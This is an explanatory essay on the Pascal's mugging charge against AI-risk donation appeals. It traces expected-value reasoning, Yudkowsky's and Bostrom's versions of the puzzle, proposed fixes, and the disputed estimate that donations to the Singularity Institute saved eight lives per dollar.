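# The Pascal's mugging charge against AI risk donation appeals

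## Background: expected value, Pascal's wager and the Singularity Institute's case for donations

The Pascal's mugging charge is an objection to appeals for donations to research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Critics first made it in about 2009 against the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded with others in 2000. The institute held that a machine much more intelligent than people might wipe them out, and it asked donors to fund work that could prevent this. Some supporters argued that, with so many lives at risk, even a very slight chance of helping made a gift to the institute worthwhile. The charge concerned this reasoning, so a critic could make it and still take the danger seriously. It is named after a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2007, which is in turn named after Pascal's wager,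 a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God.

### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a coin toss that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars on heads. The player ends up two dollars ahead with probability 1/2 and one dollar behind with probability 1/2, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or fifty cents. Not playing is worth nothing. Standard decision theory tells people to choose the act with the highest expected value, and so to play. (Decision theorists usually say "expected utility", where utility measures how much a person values an outcome. If the outcomes are lives saved and every life counts the same, the difference does not matter here.)

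The rule lets a donor compare a small, certain good with a large, doubtful one. But because only the product of probability and payoff counts, it has the awkward result that a big enough payoff can make up for any fall in the probability that leaves it above zero.

Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician, applied expected value reasoning to an infinite reward in the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He argued that believing in God was the best bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The encyclopedia reconstructs the argument from three premises: salvation has infinite value, while every other outcome has finite value; a rational person gives God's existence some probability *p* greater than zero; and a rational person maximizes expected value. The expected value of wagering for God is then ∞ × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), where *f* is the finite value of having wagered for a God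 who does not exist. That sum is infinite however small *p* is, while the expected value of wagering against God is finite, so everyone who is not certain that God does not exist ought to wager for God.

One of philosophers' two standard objections to the wager is the many-gods objection, which says that Pascal left most of the possibilities out of his calculation. Other gods might reward other beliefs, and the same reasoning supports believing in each of them. Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could argue the same way. Defenders of the wager answer that when several bets all have infinite expected value, one should pick the most probable, and that tradition or simplicity makes some gods more probable than others. This answer may be right, but it requires evidence, which the wager had seemed to make unnecessary.

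The other objection concerns the infinite payoff. Some philosophers doubt that infinite value makes sense, or that a human being could enjoy it. Others accept it for the sake of argument and show that the calculation then fails. Tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads has the same expected value as wagering for God outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. The same is true of any plan with some chance of ending in belief, and the encyclopedia gives the example of ignoring Pascal and going out for a hamburger. If every act has the same infinite expected value, the rule of maximizing expected value gives no reason to choose one over another.

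This second objection doesn't apply when the payoff is finite, since half of a finite number of lives is fewer than all of them. Pascal's mugging, a 2007 thought experiment, is a finite case in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff determines the choice. Charities also deal in finite numbers. The many-gods objection holds up better when payoffs are finite. In a comment on *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, a reader named Ian Turner asked what would follow if a charity trying to reduce the risk of extinction ended up causing it. A donor who counts small chances of enormous benefit must also count small chances of enormous harm.

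### The Singularity Institute and its donors

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. "Singularity" referred to the moment when machines would overtake human intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later funded the institute, describes the original mission as helping humanity prepare for that moment.

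The institute feared a superhuman AI with the wrong goals. Its remedy was "Friendly AI", a superhuman AI whose builders had given it goals that are good for humans. One difficulty was that such a machine might rewrite its own program. When Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they said a main research question was how to build something that keeps modifying its own source code without changing its overall goal (Karnofsky 2011). They also thought somebody had to build a Friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one. Ben Goertzel, one of the institute's advisers and a former director of research there, disagreed about the danger in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

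The institute's budget was small for its mission. Staff told Karnofsky they spent around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the institute's president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, while some visiting fellows worked for only room and board. The institute had gross receipts of $631,794 in 2009. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, it took in $914,898 in 2010 and spent $644,669, about a tenth of what it would spend in 2024.

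Most of this money came from a few people. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax returns, found heavy reliance on large gifts, where the donor had expected a broad base of small ones. In 2007 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. By the time of Karnofsky's interview, Thiel's annual contribution had risen to $250,000, between a third and a half of what the institute received.

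The institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which it started in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Admission was free until 2008. By 2010 the Summit drew more than 600 people and made a small surplus. Program income, all of which had so far come from the Summit, made up about 17% of the institute's revenue that year. The Summit was probably more useful as a way to attract potential donors.

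The institute relied on matching challenges to reach smaller donors. In these, a few wealthy backers promise to match every gift made before a deadline, up to a set total. If the backers would otherwise have kept their money, a match doubles the effect of each donated dollar. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported a $400,000 challenge backed by Thiel. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* describes an event at which Thiel's foundation offered to match up to $1,000 from each guest to each of eight groups, including the institute.

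MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), which opened a $100,000 match from five donors, promised "unusually good philanthropic returns" and explained the phrase as better odds of a good outcome and lower odds of human extinction. This is the language of expected value, but the announcement did not estimate the odds or the number of lives at stake, or calculate an expected value. It told donors that they could direct their gifts to particular grant proposals, many of which would not go ahead without the money.

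*The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) quoted Thiel's praise of the institute as "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy", meaning that a small amount could make a big difference. On Less Wrong, the discussion site the institute had founded, one commenter reported donating $5,100, the whole balance of a bank account. Another complained that phrases like "Donate now" created an artificial sense of urgency, but donated anyway.

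### Why extinction might cost more than seven billion lives

Human extinction in 2010 would have killed about seven billion people. The best-known form of the argument that extinction would be far worse than those deaths alone comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). His paper *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many people could live if humanity spread beyond the Earth.

Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Advanced technology might extract 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations per second from the resources around each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. If computers can run minds whose experiences are like ours, the supercluster could therefore support about 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once. Giving each of them a century of life, every century of delay in settling the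 supercluster costs 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives, which Bostrom put at about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second. (A century has some three billion seconds, so the exact quotient is nearer 3 × 10<sup>28</sup>. At this scale nobody minds.)

Bostrom's more cautious figure does not assume that people could exist in computers. If ten billion biological humans lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with each second of delay.

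Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of well-being, should put safety ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices might bring space settlement forward by years or decades at most. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom summed up the utilitarian's duty in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" An existential risk is one that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential.

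In Bostrom's title, "astronomical waste" refers to the cost of delay, but later writers often use the phrase for the cost of extinction. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective giving, suggests using "astronomical stakes" for the cost of extinction, meaning the value of all the people who could live in the far future.

The argument depends on moral assumptions that many people reject. It counts the failure to create a happy person as a loss comparable to the loss of an existing one, and it gives distant lives the same or nearly the same weight as present ones. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight only to people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, sudden extinction would take about forty years from each of the six billion people then living. He judged that to be in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease,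 which are very important but don't crowd out everything else. He added that if people now alive have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy the resources of the wider universe, the expected benefit to them could still be astronomical.

Bostrom did not estimate how much a donation or a research institute could lower the risk. He wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual settlement would outweigh any effect on its date. This compares safety with speed, but gives a donor no reason to think that a particular charity affects that chance at all.

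### Stakes, overall probability and marginal probability

Using Bostrom's paper to value a donation requires three quantities, and people who argued about the institute often confused two of them. The stakes are the value that would be lost in the catastrophe, whether seven billion lives or an astronomical number. The overall probability is the chance that a whole line of work, such as AI safety research, prevents the catastrophe. It cannot be higher than the chance that the catastrophe would happen without that work. The marginal probability is how much one more donation changes the overall probability. The expected value of a donation is the stakes multiplied by the marginal probability.

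Suppose, for illustration, that AI safety research has a 1% chance of preventing extinction and will cost $100 million. If every dollar contributes equally, a gift of $1,000 raises the chance of preventing extinction by one in ten million. A skeptic can correctly describe the gift as a one-in-ten-million chance, and a supporter can correctly describe it as a share in an effort with a one-in-a-hundred chance. With seven billion lives at stake, the gift saves 700 lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

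Some donated dollars contribute more than others. In 2011, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for using more funding, though a team to build Friendly AI might one day need several million dollars a year. A donation that sits in the bank adds almost nothing to the probability of success, however promising the research may be.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in the comments at GiveWell that a small marginal probability is no objection in itself. A voter in an American swing state has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet it would be odd to call voting a mugging. He thought one could just as sensibly pay for a one-in-ten-million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by a percentage point. That is an expected reduction of one in a billion, and Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations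 could achieve it. He admitted that the comparison is weakened by the fact that millions of other people vote, while very few work on preventing extinction. Karnofsky replied that he could not put the chance that the institute "will be successful" above any particular threshold. This is the overall probability of success, and the voting example does not raise it, because a research program may fail, whereas an election is certain to have a winner.

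If only the present population counts, reducing extinction risk by one in a billion is worth seven lives, and a donor has to ask whether the true reduction might be a thousand times smaller. If future people count too, the stakes can seem so large that the donor no longer needs to ask. Bostrom's cautious figure of 10<sup>23</sup> people per century comes to 10<sup>30</sup> over a billion years, so raising the chance of reaching that future by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> is worth ten billion lives, more than everyone on Earth. No one can tell a probability that small from zero by looking at a charity's staff, plans or results.

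Some people had urged Karnofsky to support the institute on these grounds, even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He told the staff that he regarded this argument as Pascal's mugging and did not accept it. They answered that others might argue that way on their behalf, but they did not. Critics who make the Pascal's mugging charge say the appeal for money works only by multiplying enormous stakes by a tiny probability. Without those stakes, they say, the chance that a donation helps is too small, or too poorly known, to justify giving.

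## 2007–2009: Yudkowsky names the problem and first denies that it applies

Yudkowsky introduced Pascal's mugging on October 19, 2007, on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) he asked how an AI should deal with tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and did not mention charities or donors. He had discussed a version of the problem with three friends, including the mathematician Peter de Blanc, in the summer of 2006, but still had no solution he was happy with. He hoped that a philosopher reading the blog might find one.

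### The threat and the number

A stranger demands five dollars. Unless he gets it, he says, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. (In the film *The Matrix*, people live in a computer simulation without knowing it. The stranger claims that our world is a simulation too, and that he has access to whatever lies outside it.)

The carets stand for the arrows in Knuth's up-arrow notation, which mathematicians use for numbers too large to write with ordinary exponents. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows make a tower of powers, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, or about 7.6 trillion. A tower one layer taller, 3^^4, has about 3.6 trillion digits. With three arrows, 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers tall. The stranger's number has four arrows and equals 3^^^(3^^^3).

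Yudkowsky combined this notation with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, which says that simpler explanations deserve more belief. The method treats every possible explanation of the world as a computer program. Before any evidence, a program *n* bits long gets a probability of about 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each extra bit halves it. A ten-bit program starts at about one in a thousand, and a hundred-bit program at about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Evidence then rules out the programs whose output does not match it. No real computer could check every program, but theorists use the method as a model of ideal reasoning.

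Solomonoff induction penalizes a program for its length but not for the time or memory it needs. Simulating 3^^^^3 people would take an unimaginable amount of computing, but the instruction to do it is short because a few symbols can specify the number.

Yudkowsky granted that the stranger's story is much more complicated than it sounds in English, and so extremely improbable. Suppose its probability is a decimal point, followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, then a 1. The Bible has roughly three million letters, so multiplying even 3^^4 by this probability would remove only about three million of its 3.6 trillion digits. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by it would make a negligible difference. If the victim is still unconvinced, the stranger can add another arrow. That might lengthen the program by eight bits and divide the story's probability by 256, but it would multiply the number of threatened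 lives by a factor too large to write out.

People are in little danger from this argument because they laugh and walk away. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that took the calculation literally. It would have no separate common sense to overrule the result, since, as he put it, "An AI is its code." If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, a minute chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives would outweigh the fate of the Earth in its calculation.

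Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than pay the mugger five dollars, but he could not say where the calculation went wrong. One possible fix was to penalize explanations that need a lot of computing. He called this a hack because it would also favor the theory that galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop would take less computing than real galaxies.

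Several commenters tried a version of the many-gods objection. They argued that the stranger might instead kill the people only if he gets the money, so the two possibilities cancel. One of them pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all anyone knows, cause a massacre in another universe, yet nobody hesitates to type it. Others answered that people who make threats are at least slightly more likely to carry them out than to do the reverse. Yudkowsky replied that the possibilities would have to cancel exactly. An AI that calculates both probabilities has no reason to get the same figure for both, and any difference between them, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would determine its choice. If the difference favored refusing, the AI would refuse for an equally absurd reason.

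Commenters in the same discussion brought up the Singularity Institute as a joke. One had suggested that a true altruist would pay, and Yudkowsky asked whether anybody cared to mug this person. Someone then asked for five dollars for the institute, warning that otherwise a man in China would die of a heart attack because Friendly AI had come too late. Another commenter complained that this was not a proper mugging and raised the stakes to the entire multiverse.

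### Hanson's leverage penalty

In the comments, Yudkowsky rejected an obvious fix, which is to say that the more people a threat would kill, the less likely it is to be true. An event does not become less likely because it would be terrible. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they could not skip the calculation by assuming that so many deaths must be improbable.

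Hanson suggested a narrower rule, that large numbers of deaths have little correlation with what "any random person claims to be able to effect". Michael Vassar, the institute's president in 2011, thought this was easy to prove, and Yudkowsky, who had at first missed Hanson's point, now saw why. If 3^^^^3 people exist, at most one of them can have sole control over whether the others live. Anyone who knows only that he is one of these people should therefore think it fantastically unlikely that he is the one in control.

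The leverage penalty lowers the prior probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people you could affect if it were true. Let *N* be the number of lives the stranger threatens, and *p* the probability that somebody has powers like his. The probability that *N* lives depend on your five dollars is then about *p*/*N*. Paying saves *N* × *p*/*N* = *p* lives in expectation, which is less than one life and doesn't depend on *N*, so the stranger gains nothing by threatening more people. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the proposed solutions, gives the example of a threat against 20 quadrillion people. The penalty assigns it a probability of about one in 20 quadrillion, and the two numbers cancel.

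One commenter asked what would happen if the stranger threatened to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. The penalty depends on the idea that you could have been any of the people involved, and someone deciding whether to pay a mugger can be fairly sure they are not a pig. Another problem is that Solomonoff induction does not include the penalty. A program in which one person has power over 3^^^^3 others can still be short, so an AI would need another way to assign probabilities.

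The penalty also affects claims that most people find reasonable. If humanity lasts for many centuries, anything done about global warming now will affect hundreds of billions or trillions of people. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the penalty would then set the initial probability that we can do anything about it at one in hundreds of billions or less, which seems much too pessimistic. A charity that claims to protect 10<sup>30</sup> future people would start with a penalty of one in 10<sup>30</sup>, enough to cancel the astronomical stakes. Evidence can raise a prior probability, and in 2013 Yudkowsky returned to how much evidence it would take.

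### De Blanc's theorem

Other commenters wanted the agent's utility function to be bounded, meaning that no outcome, however good or bad, could matter more than some fixed amount. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (December 2007), de Blanc proved that an agent like the one Yudkowsky had described needs such a bound.

The St. Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about gambling, shows how an expected value calculation can break down. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The probabilities of these outcomes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each outcome adds $1 to the expected value. Because there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the sum grows without limit.

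De Blanc's agent faces a similar sum whenever it considers an action it has not tried. It assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and those probabilities have a computable lower bound. De Blanc listed all the programs in order and let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs outputs for the action. He showed that *B*(*n*) exceeds every computable function infinitely many times. The probabilities cannot shrink fast enough to offset this growth, because their lower bound is computable. If utility is unbounded and computable, infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a payoff whose size is greater than 1 divided by the hypothesis's probability. Each contributes at least 1 to the sum, or −1 or less if the outcome is bad, so the sum does not converge. The sum always converges if utility is bounded.

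In one way this is worse than the mugging. Yudkowsky's AI pays because paying has the higher expected value, but de Blanc's agent cannot compare paying with refusing at all. It has this problem even before a mugger appears, because it already considers hypotheses with enormous payoffs.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), De Blanc extended the result to agents that choose a policy for a long series of actions, and he listed some ways to avoid it. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, have a utility function that no computer can calculate, or care about something other than its own perceptions. De Blanc had assumed that it cared only about its perceptions, which he admitted was like assuming people care about their perception of their families and not about the families themselves. He thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest answer.

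A bound has strange effects too. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes an immortal agent that reaches its bound after about a million years and then starves, because nothing it could do would improve its life. The bound is also hard to choose. If it is too high, muggers can still exploit the agent, and if it is too low, the agent stops caring while there is still good to be done. For a donor, a bound could mean that lives beyond the first hundred billion count for almost nothing. The case for AI safety research could then no longer rely on astronomical stakes, but the seven billion people alive in 2010 would still count.

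Yudkowsky had also wondered whether he was ignoring probabilities below a certain size. The same essay explains how to take money from somebody who does this. Suppose your friend treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. You offer to roll a twenty-sided die, paying him a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and collecting a fortune from him on a 20. He treats his chance of losing as zero, so he keeps playing until he is ruined. The same method works against a lower threshold if the die has more sides.

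### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom brought the problem to professional philosophers with *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue in the July 2009 issue of *Analysis*. A footnote credits Yudkowsky with the name. The dialogue doesn't mention up-arrow notation, Solomonoff induction or AI. Its mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to come back the next day with ten times what was in it.

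Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers him 2,000 times that amount, which looks like a good deal at those odds. Pascal reasonably answers that he thinks he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100.

The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of happiness by magic. Pascal has an unbounded utility function and considers 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000. He puts the probability that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>−16</sup>). The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair bet (10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−16</sup>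 = 1). The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion instead. Pascal's expected gain is now 10<sup>18</sup> × 10<sup>−16</sup> = 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the one he gives up. He can find no mistake in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

The leverage penalty doesn't help Pascal, because it counts the people affected and all the promised days are his own. The weak point is that he commits to a probability before he hears the promise, as the philosopher Peter Baumann objected in the same issue of *Analysis*. If Pascal had lowered the probability as fast as the promise grew, from 10<sup>−16</sup> for 10<sup>16</sup> days to 10<sup>−18</sup> for 10<sup>18</sup> days, the mugger could never have offered him better than a fair bet. Pascal had reasoned much like this about the 20,000 livres. But he would need a reason to think probabilities always fall this fast, and Yudkowsky's original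 point was that under Solomonoff induction they don't.

Bostrom's version uses much smaller numbers than Yudkowsky's, which matters when people apply the name to charities. A hypothesis that takes a hundred extra bits to describe loses a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup> in prior probability, which is enough to offset 10<sup>30</sup> future lives, but no description of reasonable length could offset 3^^^^3. An appeal based on astronomical stakes may fail for the ordinary reason that its claims are too improbable, without raising the puzzle about Solomonoff induction. People came to call both cases Pascal's mugging. The Less Wrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) dismisses the broader usage, which covers any argument from low probabilities and huge stakes, as a "bastardized version".

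### "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy"

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, posted on March 18, 2009, four months before Bostrom's dialogue came out, Yudkowsky complained that people were too quick to mention Pascal. He had remarked over lunch that if the human species could have an infinite future, missing it would outweigh every finite mistake, and somebody asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. He wrote that he constantly heard the same response to cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. When supporters say that success could bring a thousand or more extra years of life, listeners think of Pascal.

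Yudkowsky replied that Pascal's wager fails because the Christian God, as a detailed hypothesis, has a tiny probability, and because other gods just as improbable would punish people for believing in him. The size of the payoff was not a fault. He said critics of cryonics noticed its large payoff and assumed that it shared the wager's faults. By his account, they reasoned that with such a large payoff, the argument for cryonics would work even if the probability of success were tiny. They then concluded that the probability is tiny and that there is no point in thinking about it. That conclusion about the probability doesn't follow. A lottery ticket with a big enough prize would be worth buying even at long odds, but you can't infer the odds from that.

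Yudkowsky thought that cryonics and an infinite future were both reasonably likely, whatever their payoffs. In his view, cryonics would work if the brain stores memories the way neuroscientists think it does, the cryonics companies survive and technology keeps advancing. He considered waking up in a dystopia that forbids suicide possible, but too unlikely to offset the good outcomes. An infinite future is harder to defend, because known physics allows a finite amount of matter to do only a finite amount of computing, and the universe expands too fast for anyone to collect an infinite amount of matter. But many simple sets of physical laws would allow computing to go on forever, and one more discovery as big as quantum mechanics might show that ours do.

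The logical point is correct, and Yudkowsky was still making it four years later, in a 2013 comment that begins *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. But it doesn't show that any particular probability is high, and a listener who has heard about the thousand years but not the odds can reasonably ask what the odds are. The lunchtime question was also fair. As with Pascal's infinite reward, any probability above zero would be enough. Yudkowsky conceded in the post that the finite version of the wager remained a serious problem for people who use Solomonoff-style probabilities.

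The post does not mention the Singularity Institute or its donors, although both could have used the same defense. If a disaster caused by AI is likely, a warning about it is not Pascal's wager just because many lives are at stake. But someone who pays for cryonics gets the whole chance that it works, whereas a donor gets only the marginal change that the donation makes to the probability of averting disaster, which can be tiny even when the danger is great. The best-known estimate of what a donation to the institute achieves, eight lives saved per dollar, came after Yudkowsky's post.

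## 2009–2011: The estimate of eight lives saved per dollar

Anna Salamon, who had recently joined the Singularity Institute's research staff, gave the first and last talks at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. In the closing talk, "How Much It Matters to Know What Matters", she said that each $100 of funding would save about 800 lives. Others restated this as eight lives per dollar. The figure does not depend on astronomical stakes, because Salamon counted only the roughly seven billion people then alive and multiplied that number by a probability of about 7%.

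### The calculation

Much of the talk was about making estimates in general. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the Summit live, reported that Salamon began by complaining that people act out roles instead of pursuing goals. Her example was students who spend four years in medical school because they think being a doctor is important, without first comparing salaries. She recommended writing down even inaccurate estimates, but not trusting them too much. Yudkowsky skimmed the video in 2013 and commented on it in *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. He thought the talk was mainly about the value of information, meaning how much a decision would improve if one learned more before making it. A rough calculation can be off by a factor of ten and still show that a question deserves more study.

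Salamon then applied the method to AI. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a Less Wrong post by somebody who had watched the talk, lists her four probabilities. She gave an 80% chance that people eventually build AI, if nothing else wipes them out first. She gave an 80% chance that this AI would kill everyone if it had no safeguards, a 40% chance that people manage to build the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is what saves them. Multiplied together, these come to

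0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0768,

which she gave as 7%. It is the chance that AI arrives, would have killed everyone, and doesn't because of work that people were already doing in 2009. In other words, it is an overall probability. Multiplying it by seven billion lives gives about 540 million lives saved in expectation, or 490 million if one starts from the rounded 7%. Her slide described the stakes as seven billion lives plus all future generations, so she meant the seven billion as a minimum.

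The 7% was the chance of a good outcome, but The New Atlantis's reporter took it for the risk from AI and guessed that it meant a 7% chance of the world ending. Salamon's figures imply a much higher risk. If there is a 60% chance that people fail to build safeguards, the probability that AI kills everyone is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38%.

To get eight lives per dollar, Salamon must have divided roughly 500 million lives by a cost of something like $60–70 million. This cost is derived from her answer, not quoted from the talk. At eight lives per dollar, 490 million lives cost about $61 million and 540 million cost about $67 million. She also said that half a day of somebody's time would save about 800 lives, the same as $100. If she used one total for both, she was valuing half a day's work at $100. At 500 half-days to the working year, the whole effort would take between 1,200 and 1,350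 years of one person's work.

Even the lower figure was about 120 times the institute's annual spending, so Salamon was either counting many years of future work or including researchers outside the institute. This point came up again when people argued about whose dollars she had meant.

She warned the audience, "Don't trust this calculation too much." She said it contained many simplifications and estimated figures, and that they should work it out again more carefully if the stakes might be high. But she added that she had discussed it with a lot of people and "the bargain seems robust". If AI improved gradually rather than in a sudden leap (a "soft takeoff"), she said, the answer might be ten times lower, but a little money or time would still do an unprecedented amount of good. According to The New Atlantis, she concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks,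 and should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

### How wrong it would have to be

Salamon could consistently doubt her estimate and still think that donating was a good bargain, as long as no reasonable correction would make it a bad one. GiveWell estimated in 2009 that VillageReach, a charity that helps deliver vaccines in poor countries, would save lives for under $1,000 each. Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, or 12.5 cents per life, would have to be 8,000 times too high for a gift to AI safety to do no better than a gift to VillageReach.

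That margin may be less safe than it sounds, because a product of guesses can be wrong by a large factor even if no single guess looks absurd. If each of the four probabilities is three times too high, their product is 81 times too high. If the work would also cost $6 billion instead of $60 million, the estimate is too high by another factor of 100, or 8,100 in total.

The probabilities also had very different support. Salamon had argued for the second one at length in her opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. She said that almost any goal would be better served by using the matter and space that people take up for something else, so a powerful AI would destroy people unless somebody had specifically designed it not to. A listener who accepts this should expect AI without safeguards to be very dangerous, but the argument gives no reason to choose 80% over 50%.

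Salamon said much less about the chance that current work would be what saved people. She called a controlled "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs ever more intelligent AI, a tall order, and said its builders would have to get it right the first time. She thought moral psychology and theoretical computer science could make incremental progress toward it. A reader could agree with all of this and put the chance that current work would be what saved people at 30%, 3% or 0.03%. The estimate of lives saved per dollar would be 1,000 times higher at 30% than at 0.03%.

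The viewer who copied out her figures worried instead that the work might do harm. He gave a 20% chance that intelligence is "conceptually clean", so that a researcher could prove things about an AI's behavior. For that case he used Salamon's 7%, and 7% of 20% is 1.4%. He gave a 60% chance that intelligence is messy, so that people would have to build AI partly by experiment. For that case he lowered three of her four probabilities, to 70%, 30% and 20%, which made the product about 3%, and 3% of 60% is 1.8%. The two cases therefore mattered about equally. But the Singularity Institute worked only on the clean kind, and he thought it discouraged work on the messy kind. He reasoned that if AI turned out to be messy, donations to the institute might lead to deaths.

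This objection concerns whether the donation helps or hurts, so multiplying by a smaller probability cannot represent it. A commenter answered that most academic research was already on messy AI, so one more unit of work on clean AI was probably worth more. Another complained that a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" was "entirely devoid of content". Someone else had built a calculator with Salamon's numbers as the defaults and found huge returns for almost any research on existential risk. That result weakens the case for the institute in particular, because a donor who accepts the method still has to ask whether work on pandemics or nuclear war would do more.

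Finally, Salamon's division gives an average. It spreads the 7% evenly over $60–70 million, as if every dollar did the same good. Since the institute had no immediate plans for more money in early 2011, the next dollar it received would probably have done less good than the average one. A commenter on the viewer's post wrote that the marginal effect of one's own actions mattered more for deciding what to do.

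### The fundraising thread of July 2011

The figure came up again in the comments on the Singularity Institute's (2011) $125,000 matching challenge, where a donor cited it as a reason to give. Peter Wildeford, another commenter, replied that eight lives per dollar was "an awful, awful lot" and that if the claim was true he would be spending his money on the institute. He asked for evidence that the number was right, as a careful donor should. Someone else thought that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that was probably wrong.

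A commenter called steven0461 restated the claim in terms of risk. Eight lives out of seven billion is one in 875 million, so each dollar would lower the chance of extinction by roughly one in a billion. Doubling the institute's $500,000 budget for one year would therefore lower it by about one in 2,000. Vassar, the institute's president, agreed.

The three versions are equivalent, but they sound very different. Eight lives per dollar sounds too good to be true, and one in a billion sounds negligible. People routinely deal with risks of one in 2,000, however, and buy insurance against smaller ones. The one-in-2,000 version is also easier to examine, because someone who knows what the institute did with its last half-million dollars can ask whether doing as much again would raise humanity's chance of survival by that much. That is a bold claim for a year's work by a small staff, but people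 can debate it without invoking Pascal's mugging.

Jacob Steinhardt, who later became a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, did not think the figure was believable. He argued that people should start by thinking an opportunity this good is very improbable, and should need a lot of evidence to change their minds. He also said that people meet many sketchy arguments for extreme conclusions and that believing them is a bad general strategy, so he wanted to know how this argument differed. He added that he meant no offense to Salamon and looked forward to reading her paper once she had written it.

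Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor to Less Wrong, answered that estimates are the best anyone has, since a danger may come without a warning that meets a given standard of rigor. He argued that although any one uncertain project may well fail, avoiding all of them guarantees that a person will not help.

Steinhardt replied that he would eagerly support such projects if there were a great many of them, since some would then probably succeed, but he did not think there were. He guessed that even unlimited funding for research on existential risk would lower the total risk by only about 1%. He admitted he was confused about what followed from this, because anything one person does will change the risk only slightly, but it felt different to him if society as a whole could lower the risk by a lot. He also thought that people were very bad at estimating small probabilities, and that his 1%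 could easily be a gross overestimate, while an estimate of 5% would be less likely to be so far off.

Steinhardt relied on the overall probability, as Karnofsky did with Beckstead, for a better reason than a dislike of small numbers. A donor can check a small marginal probability if it is a known share of a larger effort's chance of success and people can judge that chance. If the whole effort's chance is too small to judge, dividing it among the donors does not make each share easier to check.

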